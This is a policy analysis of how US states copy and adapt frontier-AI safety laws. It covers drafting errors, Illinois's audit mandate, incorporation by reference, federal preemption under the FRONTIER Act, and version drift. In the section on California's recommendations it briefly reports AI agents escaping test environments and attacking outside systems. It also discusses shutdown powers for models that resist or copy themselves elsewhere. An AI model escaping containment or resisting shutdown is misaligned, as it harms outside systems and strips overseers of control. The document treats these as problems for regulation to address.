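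Different definitions create more work than different deadlines because they apply to far more events. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company looks into 200 suspicious events a year and four turn out to be reportable. Sending each report to two more states takes an hour per state, or eight hours a year. If one state had its own definition of an incident and applying it took two hours per event, the company would spend another 400 hours a year, mostly on events it never reports. It would also have more chances to misclassify an event.

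Companies already face this problem between Europe and the United States. A model that breaks into another firm's database without injuring anyone has probably caused a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, but the state laws may not cover it. The company has to analyse the event twice, once under the Code and once for all three states, which use the same definition.

A shared form would save some of the remaining work. The European Commission published a template for serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models in November 2025, MLex (2025) reported. Legislators who want to borrow it should not confuse it with the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the guidance covers only high-risk systems, which have a separate reporting duty.

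Illinois's SB 315 is a smaller step toward common formats. It requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other laws does, but it does not specify which one. If every company chooses its own, researchers will still have to do much of the comparison by hand.

### Small changes in wording

Drafters often change a word or two as they copy, sometimes without meaning to change the law. A reviewer can test these changes the same way, by asking whether a company could obey the new wording but break the original.

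California's law requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each topic, and New York's requires one that describes how the developer "handles" it. Gluck thinks this may make no practical difference, though "handles" might suggest that New York expects more information about what the company actually does. New York also added the words "in detail", which matter more but are left out of the comparison.

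In California, a framework can probably cover outside evaluation in one sentence saying that the company uses none, since developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. Changing "approaches" to "handles" would not clearly make that sentence inadequate. But New York requires a description "in detail", so it could object to a single sentence. Requiring detail is a safe change because any framework detailed enough for New York will also satisfy California. Illinois went back to California's wording and lost the improvement.

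Small changes in wording affect who controls the schedule for internal-use summaries. In California, large developers send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they have "specified". In New York, the developer must have "requested" the other schedule, and the office must agree to it. A company that prefers to report once a year can therefore argue in California that its schedule is reasonable, but needs permission in New York. Illinois kept "specified" but added "agreed upon by the Agency" at the end of the sentence, where it might refer to the schedule or only to the written updates. A drafter should choose one version rather than combine them.

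Illinois also defines a frontier developer in the present tense, as a person who "trains" a frontier model, while California and New York cover a person who "has trained" one. A company that trained a model in 2026 and still sells it, but has stopped training new ones, could argue that it is no longer a frontier developer in Illinois. A court would probably reject that argument, since the law also regulates the release and use of finished models. But the change in tense makes the argument possible and has no benefit.

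The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, would have made a larger change to the same definition. If an unrelated person modified a model, the original developer would not have counted as the developer of the new version, and the person who modified it would have counted only if they met the definition independently. Legislators dropped the clause before passing the bill. This kept the definition close to California's, but it left all three states without an explicit rule on who counts as the developer when a stranger downloads and retrains a model. A state could add that rule in a separate section without changing the definition.

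Some copying mistakes are plainly accidents:

- Illinois exempts whistleblower reports "made under Section 30" from its public records law. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 is about how the act relates to other laws, and nobody makes reports under it.
- New York exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, but its drafters had moved that duty to section 1422.
- Both states' registration sections penalise operating a "large frontier model" without registering. Neither law defines the term. The defined terms are "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".
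- New York's list of legal persons includes a "business trust". In Illinois this became a "business, trust".

The comma is harmless, and courts would probably read the other provisions as legislators intended. But an employee deciding whether to report a dangerous model should not have to rely on a judge to correct a section number. California's original has the correct reference for each exemption. Drafters introduced the errors when they rearranged and renumbered the text, and someone could have found them in an afternoon by checking every cross-reference.

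### The dispute over audits

Illinois's annual audit is the largest addition to California's text. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's provisions on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and anything else the auditor reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

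The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated from the requirements, how good its internal controls are and how the auditor reached these conclusions. Another part of the act covers incident reporting, so the auditor checks it only indirectly, through the company's promises in its framework.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the company must also give "the audit report" to the agency and the Attorney General. But under the statute they receive only the redacted version, and the company may withhold the rest even if they ask for it. This seems a mistake, because the same officials receive confidential summaries of internal risks, so the state could trust them with a full audit. A state copying the section should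 give its regulator the unredacted report.

Critics mostly attacked the lack of auditors and auditing standards. In committee in May, Senator John Curran, a Republican, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators amended the bill to set out who could do the audits, what the audits should include and how to protect proprietary information. That seems to have satisfied Curran, whom LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as a chief co-sponsor from May 27.

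The technology industry still objected. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, said auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. CCIA, another trade association, added in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) that nobody licenses or oversees AI auditors. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the burden impossible and warned of penalties of up to $3 million, although the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* urged Illinois to wait for results from states that had already legislated.

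Among supporters, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replies that the 2028 start leaves enough time to develop auditing methods and that the law itself will encourage people to do so. It also argues that the auditor only has to check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

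The critics are right about standards. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies write the standards and accountants train in them. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI. The act does not appoint anyone to write them, and the Illinois agency has no general rulemaking power it could use to do so.

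Their point about subjectivity is weaker. How subjective the audit is depends largely on the framework, which the company writes. If the company commits to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before every release, an auditor can check the records to see whether it did. But the auditor has to decide what is appropriate if the company commits only to "appropriate evaluation". Assessing internal controls will take more judgement, but accountants routinely do this at other companies.

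This gives companies an incentive to promise less, because doing so makes their audits easier. The NYU centre recognises that the audits will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks. New York's "in detail" requirement may help, since a company will probably use one framework in all three states.

Waiting for California and New York would not have produced evidence about audits, because neither state requires them. Illinois's timetable is also less rushed than it looks. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so auditors will have had two years to practise on real documents before the first Illinois audit.

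The lack of standards may well harm the public more than the companies. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody can strike a lenient auditor off a register. A careless company is more likely to find an auditor who will pass it than an honest company is to fail because an auditor demands the impossible.

A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing a minimum list of records that every auditor must examine, and by rejecting reports from auditors who don't follow it. The next state to copy from New York and Illinois should adopt both New York's rulemaking office and Illinois's audits, since each state has only one of the two.

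## Legal ways to adopt an outside standard

A legislature can give an outside standard legal force by copying its words into a statute, as Illinois mostly did with California's law. It can also cite the text without reproducing it, or treat a company that obeys another set of rules as having obeyed the local ones. The method determines who can change the duty later, and sometimes whether the public can read it for free. Congress could take much of this choice away from the states by overriding their laws.

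### Copying the words

Drafters who copy a law take the enacted text, replace the names of agencies and the references to other statutes, check the definitions against local law and put the result through the legislature as an ordinary bill. A copied clause might require developers to send incident reports to Illinois's emergency agency instead of California's. Drafters sometimes copy the stated reasons for the law too. One frontier bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats, almost word for word, SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may need legislation in future and that safety depends partly on developers taking due care.

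Copying the text into state law is the safest method legally. Legislators vote on every word, nobody outside the state can alter the text afterwards, and anyone can read it in the state's code. But each copy needs careful editing, as the broken cross-references in New York and Illinois show, and it doesn't update when the original changes. Copying also suits statutes better than technical standards. Nobody owns the copyright in a statute, but ISO sells its standards and would probably object on copyright grounds if a legislature copied ISO/IEC 42001 into its code.

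### Citing a fixed edition

Incorporation by reference gives an outside text legal force by citing it. The drafters name the publisher, title and edition, say who must comply with which parts, and make a copy available for the public to inspect. A static clause might require every large frontier developer to run a management system that meets the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001. If ISO revised the standard in 2028, the 2023 edition would remain the law until the legislature amended the clause.

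American federal agencies use static references in their regulations. The Office of the Federal Register approves each reference for a single edition, so later revisions do not apply. Courts seldom object to static references, because the lawmakers could have read the text they were adopting. The main weakness is that the cited edition goes out of date.

### Citing whatever edition is current

A dynamic clause would require the same developer to meet ISO/IEC 42001 "as amended from time to time". The drafters leave out the edition and, if they are careful, assign an official to announce each revision. The law then stays current without further legislation, but an ISO committee can change Illinois law without a vote in Illinois.

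American courts have objected for more than a century to laws that let private parties set binding rules. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a privately written text. If legislators wanted a rule from the code, the court wrote, they should put it in a bill and pass it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court rejected a federal law that let most coal producers and miners fix wages and hours for everyone else in the industry.

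Private bodies may still help. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private corporation help run a telephone and internet subsidy programme because the corporation advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decisions. Some state courts also allow dynamic references to standards that a private body writes mainly for its own purposes, such as those for accrediting medical schools. State constitutions differ, so drafters need local advice, but they can reduce the risk by having an agency review each new edition and adopt it by rule. Of the three states with frontier-AI laws, only New York has given its office the general rulemaking power to do this.

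The same objection applies to a foreign government. A state law that required compliance with the EU's Code of Practice, including future amendments, would let officials in Brussels change duties under American law, and American voters cannot remove those officials. Countries that regularly accept foreign rules tend to keep some control over whether new ones apply. Norway, for example, takes on much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area, but a joint committee has to adopt each new act before it applies there.

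Illinois may have unintentionally written a dynamic reference. Its audit section requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and names no edition. If an association of AI auditors published standards and the profession accepted them, those standards might become part of Illinois law without any official approving them.

### Law that people have to buy

Many standards bodies fund their work partly by selling copies of their standards. When a statute cites such a standard, people have to pay to find out what the law requires. Much of the case law on this problem comes from lawsuits involving Public.Resource.Org, a California non-profit that posts legal texts online for free.

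American courts have gradually moved toward free access. In 2002 a federal appeals court let a man post the building codes of two Texas towns, reasoning that a model code becomes law when a town enacts it and that nobody owns the law. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations to its official code, because the legislature counted as their author. That decision did not settle the status of privately written standards, but in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post those incorporated into law, because non-commercial posting was fair use. The ruling does not require publishers to provide free copies.

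In Europe, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overruled it, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for refusal. The case concerned access to documents held by an EU institution, so it did not abolish copyright in the standards.

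An earlier judgment by the same court bears more directly on ISO standards. In 2022 the court upheld an EU tobacco directive that relied on ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, although the EU had not published those methods in its Official Journal. It ruled that without that publication the methods could not bind the public, but they could bind companies with access to the official text through standards bodies. By this reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 could bind a frontier developer, which can easily afford a copy. The developer's access doesn't help an employee or a researcher who wants to check whether it is complying.

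SB 53 mostly avoids these problems because it only requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards. However, if a developer makes a binding promise in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the public can read the promise for free but has to buy the standard to find out what it requires.

European AI standards pose less of a delegation problem because a company can ignore a harmonised standard and show compliance with the AI Act in another way. The standard also has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, so a public authority makes the final decision. A country outside the EU has no part in that decision, so it should cite a specific edition of the standard. The Code of Practice is easier to cite because anyone can download it, but the citation still needs a date because the EU may revise the Code.

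Legislators may soon face this choice for audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO for objective ways to document compliance, at a panel in Washington on December 1. A state that follows his suggestion should get the publisher to agree to free read-only access before citing its standard, because the publisher has much less reason to agree once the citation is law.

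### Accepting compliance with another regime

An equivalence clause leaves the local duty in place but lets a company meet it by obeying someone else's rules. In Illinois, as Morrison Foerster explains, the state emergency agency consults the Attorney General and then lists on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance document that qualifies. Its requirements on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and independent audits must be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will rely on a listed text satisfies the corresponding Illinois duties "to the extent" that it meets the federal ones.

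Those three words are worth copying. Under them, a developer that files its federal incident reports and skips its federal audit has met Illinois's reporting duty but not its audit duty.

California and New York have similar clauses, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only Illinois requires the federal regime to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. Without that condition, a developer might avoid the audit requirement, the most distinctive duty in the Illinois Act, by opting into a federal scheme without audits.

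California's clause, though known as a safe harbour, excuses a developer only from the section it appears in, which covers critical safety incidents. The developer would still have to publish a framework. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules but doesn't have to, whereas the Illinois agency must list any that qualify. A developer that opts for the federal rules in California and then breaks them has also broken state law. However, the federal rules don't have to require reports to California, so the state could designate a regime and stop receiving the information it passed the law to get. Other states should make receiving a copy of the reports a condition.

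This is hypothetical until a federal regime qualifies. The regime need not be a statute, because guidance documents can count. A nonbinding federal document could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it as a way of complying with state law.

### A bill that would have accepted the EU's rules

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied equivalence to liability. It would have protected frontier-model developers from liability for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report on the model.

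A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the released ones.

Accepting the EU's rules is reasonable, because the Code of Practice is stricter than any of the state laws and the big developers that signed it already do the work it requires. But the bill counted a developer as compliant if it "agrees to be bound", without expressly requiring it to keep the agreement. The federal option was even looser, since a developer only had to submit to testing and would qualify even if its model did badly. The bill also didn't specify which version of the EU's requirements applied.

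Another clause accepted compliance with any other state's "substantially similar" framework. It assigned no official to decide which frameworks qualified, so a court would probably have had to decide after a disaster. The whole Act would have lapsed as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if those gave developers no protection from lawsuits.

SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois did enact in 2026, accepts only federal rules and gives developers no such shield. A government that wants to use the EU Code could combine the better parts of both bills. It could accept the July 2025 version of the safety chapter to the extent that the developer actually complies with it, and require copies of whatever the developer sends to the AI Office.

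Equivalence becomes mutual recognition when two governments accept each other's rules. The EU does this for many goods. Since the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, a product lawfully on sale in one member state can generally be sold in the others, unless a government has a good reason to object. California, New York and Illinois could easily do the same for incident reports, since their definitions and forms match. Mutual recognition of safety duties would be riskier, because a developer could choose the recognised state with the laxest rules, and people in all the others would bear the risk.

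### Uniformity from above

A state chooses whether to accept someone else's rules, but under preemption Congress makes that choice. Suppose a federal statute gave developers 15 days to report an incident. Illinois could still require a report within 72 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but would have to accept 15 days if it were a ceiling. States also preempt their own cities' rules. California and Illinois bar local rules on frontier AI, while New York's law doesn't address the subject.

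In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have restricted state laws without creating federal duties. The leading proposal since then, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state duties with federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

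In several respects the bill is stronger than the laws it would displace. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual audits for large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. The summary defines theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, with no mention of injury. Breaking the transparency or verification duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce those duties. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, but only the federal Attorney General could sue for that penalty.

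In exchange, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the section targets. The word "new" fits that aim poorly, because a state could argue that a law it has already enacted is not new.

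On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard.

| State provision | July text (ceiling) | November redraft (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audits | Displaced | Survive if they protect people better than the federal audits |
| Illinois's 72-hour deadline | Displaced | Survives if the federal deadline is longer |
| California's narrow definition of an incident | Displaced | Displaced if the federal definition is broader |
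| Whistleblower rules | Probably survive, since they are outside the three areas | Probably survive |
| Rules to protect children from chatbots | Survive | Survive |

Both columns show how the clauses would work if courts read them as the sponsors intend. A floor is harder to apply than the table suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a court compared whole statutes, it would have to weigh Illinois's audits against its narrow incident definition, and there is no obvious way to do that. Comparing one provision at a time would be more workable, and Congress should specify that method.

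A floor would also make the equivalence clauses useful, because a developer with similar state and federal duties could satisfy both with the same work. Some state duties would still have no federal equivalent. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years. That company would fall short of the $1 billion in spending that makes a developer "large" in the July text, so it would have no federal audit to offer instead.

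### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, so the scope of the override is unknown. It could cover only state laws on frontier safety or far more. Thune negotiated as majority leader and Cruz as committee chair, positions their party will lose when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

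Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. It would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ most in emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order and the developer would have to challenge it afterwards. Both bills would stop other parts of the federal government from suspending a model on these grounds, so they would centralise power within the federal government as well as take it from the states. Anthropic would have to obey whichever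 bill passed, so its preference for the slower procedure may partly reflect its own interests.

### The case for a ceiling and the case against

Supporters of a single national rule argue mainly that following many laws is costly. Rep. Jay Obernolte says his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Schruers argues that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. His example was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but the frontier laws haven't produced it. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate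 depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating the effect of preempting three laws that cover a handful of companies.

The better argument for federal law is that the danger crosses state lines. Even some opponents of broad preemption accept this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states should keep authority over issues like deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks. Yet he was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a June letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals. The signatories warned that technology companies would use the provision to attack state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

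The two sponsors then narrowed the preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the preemption would never expire, that its loose wording might override patient and consumer safety laws, and that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

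Its most serious objection was that state laws would fall immediately, while the system of licensed verifiers would take years to build. The bill's text supports this worry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the very largest developers up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on August 28. Even if the first verifier received a licence that day, no developer would need to hire one until August 28, 2028, almost eighteen months after the state laws fell. The first Illinois audits would have begun in January 2028.

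Congress could fix this by preempting each state duty on the day the matching federal duty starts. Industry would still get its single rulebook, but later. Capitol Releases quotes AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, as supporting the bill but wanting state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready.

Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, would go further. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law, which they do even without a preemption clause. This would preserve additions like the Illinois audits, but companies would have to wait for lawsuits to find out which state rules survived.

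A floor seems the better choice while there is so little evidence about which duties work. A ceiling would lock in the federal text just as states begin testing audits, and its mistakes would apply nationwide. If states later add duties that actually conflict, Congress can preempt those specifically. The argument for a floor is weaker for definitions and report forms, where variation is most burdensome and yields the least evidence about what works. Congress could reasonably set a ceiling for those alone.

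### What states can expect from Washington

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted by implication. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but political pressure can stop a bill from passing. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier bill. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

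The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress might combine the bill with others for a December floor vote. Trahan's redraft changed those plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the redraft by December 1 and that Trahan might proceed without him. The redraft would expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress.

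Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a floor more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would.

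A state that waits for Congress may therefore wait through 2027. If it legislates now, it can limit the damage from a later federal law by including an equivalence clause and putting its whistleblower rules in a separate section that can remain in force without the rest.

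## Keeping adopted rules current and comparable

A state that legislates now may also be copying text that will soon change. Version drift is the gap between a revised model standard and its unrevised copies. New York's and Illinois's versions of SB 53 take effect on January 1, 2027. About six weeks earlier, California published recommendations for a much stricter successor.

### What California recommends

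Governor Newsom ordered the work on September 18, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until November 16 and asked them to consider some ideas from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, had four outside advisers, including Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

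SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed evaluators would turn them into tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. CalMatters reports that the state might assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

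California has already made some of this law through two recently signed acts. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, even if a model resists or copies itself elsewhere. If danger was imminent and the developer could not or would not contain it, the state could order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once and remain in force during a court challenge unless the court suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من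 الشركات* reports that the drafters concede an important limit on this power, which is that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers.

Another group of proposals concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI research done by AI, and the state could cap that share. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan and says this is the part he would least like to lose. He warns that the law must define AI research carefully, or companies will relabel the work to avoid the cap.

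Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. The deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53 in 2025.

### Where the bill stands

On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislative calendar made that very unlikely. California's two-year session ended on November 30, and all pending bills expired. The new legislature will meet for about two hours on December 7 and then recess until January 4, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor, legislative expert Chris Micheli says in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special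 legislative session* (2026).

By December 1, Newsom was describing a set of bills that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted from the recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) notes that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. In early December, no bill was formally before the legislature. Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. Such an order can set agency staff to work but cannot impose the new duties on developers.

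Becerra has called the recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin notes that this list omits the cap on automated research.

When a law takes effect depends on how it is passed. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Under California's constitution, a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, unless it is an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. CalMatters reports that a special-session law could take effect immediately, but this is true only of urgency measures. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass an urgency measure alone, but a handful of them could demand concessions in return for their votes.

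### What the copying states must decide

| Subject | SB 53 now | California's recommendation | Decision for the copying states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 48 hours | Whether to shorten their own 72 hours |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Usually not reportable | Reportable | Whether to add the category |
| Outside verification | Not required | Licensed evaluators | Whether to accept California's licences |
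| Emergency shutdown | No state power | State order, effective at once | Whether to create their own power or rely on California's |
| AI research done by AI | No specific rule | Quarterly reports and a possible cap | Whether to require reports, and with which definition |

The new deadline would cause little trouble, and New York and Illinois could leave their 72 hours alone.

The wider definition of an incident matters more. If only California starts counting escapes that hurt nobody, its total will rise while the other states' totals stay the same, and a careless reader will conclude that California has more dangerous models. Even New York's oversight office, which can write rules, probably can't add a category of incident that the statute leaves out. Both other legislatures would therefore probably have to amend their laws to add California's new category to the four they already share.

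Illinois could benefit from the drift. Its law doesn't provide for licensing evaluators, but if California licenses them in 2027, Illinois legislators could require developers to use one of those evaluators for the audits that start in 2028.

Copying a shutdown power makes less sense. An order from California to a developer in San Francisco would probably protect people in New York too, so a similar power in New York would be useful mainly if California's officials hesitated. It may also face the same lawsuits as California's. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the state is reaching beyond its borders, denying them due process and restricting speech.

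Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced New York's own successor bill at the end of October, before California had published anything. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes state-licensed examiners, quarterly reports on automated AI research and a power for the state to limit the computing power used in training. The bill would also cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including those with no products or revenue. The Attorney General would have to go to court to halt a dangerous activity, whereas California's officials could act first. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million.

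New York's legislative session also ends this year, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. They and the California drafters could agree in January on one definition of automated AI research. Otherwise, each developer will have to classify its computing twice every quarter, and neither state will be able to check its figures against the other's. They could also agree that each state will recognise the other's licences for evaluators, so that the few qualified people have to apply only once.

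A state that has no frontier law yet can enact the existing text, with the extra category of incident, before California finishes. It can put off the rest of California's new ideas until there is a bill to read.

### How far behind copies fall

The Food Code is a good guide to how long version drift can last. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes it as a model for rules on restaurants, grocery shops and places such as nursing homes, but it has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. The FDA published the first edition in 1993, a new one every two years until 2001, then one every four years until 2017, and the next in 2022.

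| State | Edition adopted | Published | In force in the state | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 2013 | November 2013 | January 2019 | About 5 years |
| Texas | 2017 | February 2018 | August 2021 | 3½ years |
| North Carolina | 2017 | February 2018 | October 2021 | 3 years 8 months |
| Washington | 2017 | February 2018 | March 2022 | 4 years |

These four states are not a random sample, but they show how a delay of several years can leave rules out of date. Minnesota's were already outdated when they took effect, because the FDA had published the 2017 edition. Washington's rules were current for less than a year.

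Adopted rules keep ageing until the next update, so the delay at adoption understates how old they are while in force. If a state adopts an edition L years after publication and keeps it for T years, the text is L + T/2 years old on average over that period. North Carolina adopted the 2009 edition after about 2.8 years and kept it for about 9.1, so the text was roughly 7.4 years old on average and almost 12 on its last day in force.

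An old edition of the Food Code is still useful because most of the text, such as the cooking temperature for chicken, stays the same. But it lacks later changes. The 2022 edition added sesame to the list of major allergens, for example, so a state that still uses the 2017 list has to deal with sesame some other way. As with building codes, a state can fall behind without anyone deciding to keep the old edition.

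Frontier AI changes much faster than food. A state five years behind in December 2026 would be using rules from December 2021, nearly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The drafters of those rules would have had no reason to address AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

### Who should update the rules

A state could avoid the delay by adopting California's law "as amended from time to time", but it would face the constitutional objections to dynamic references. It is safer to give someone inside the state the job of updating the rules.

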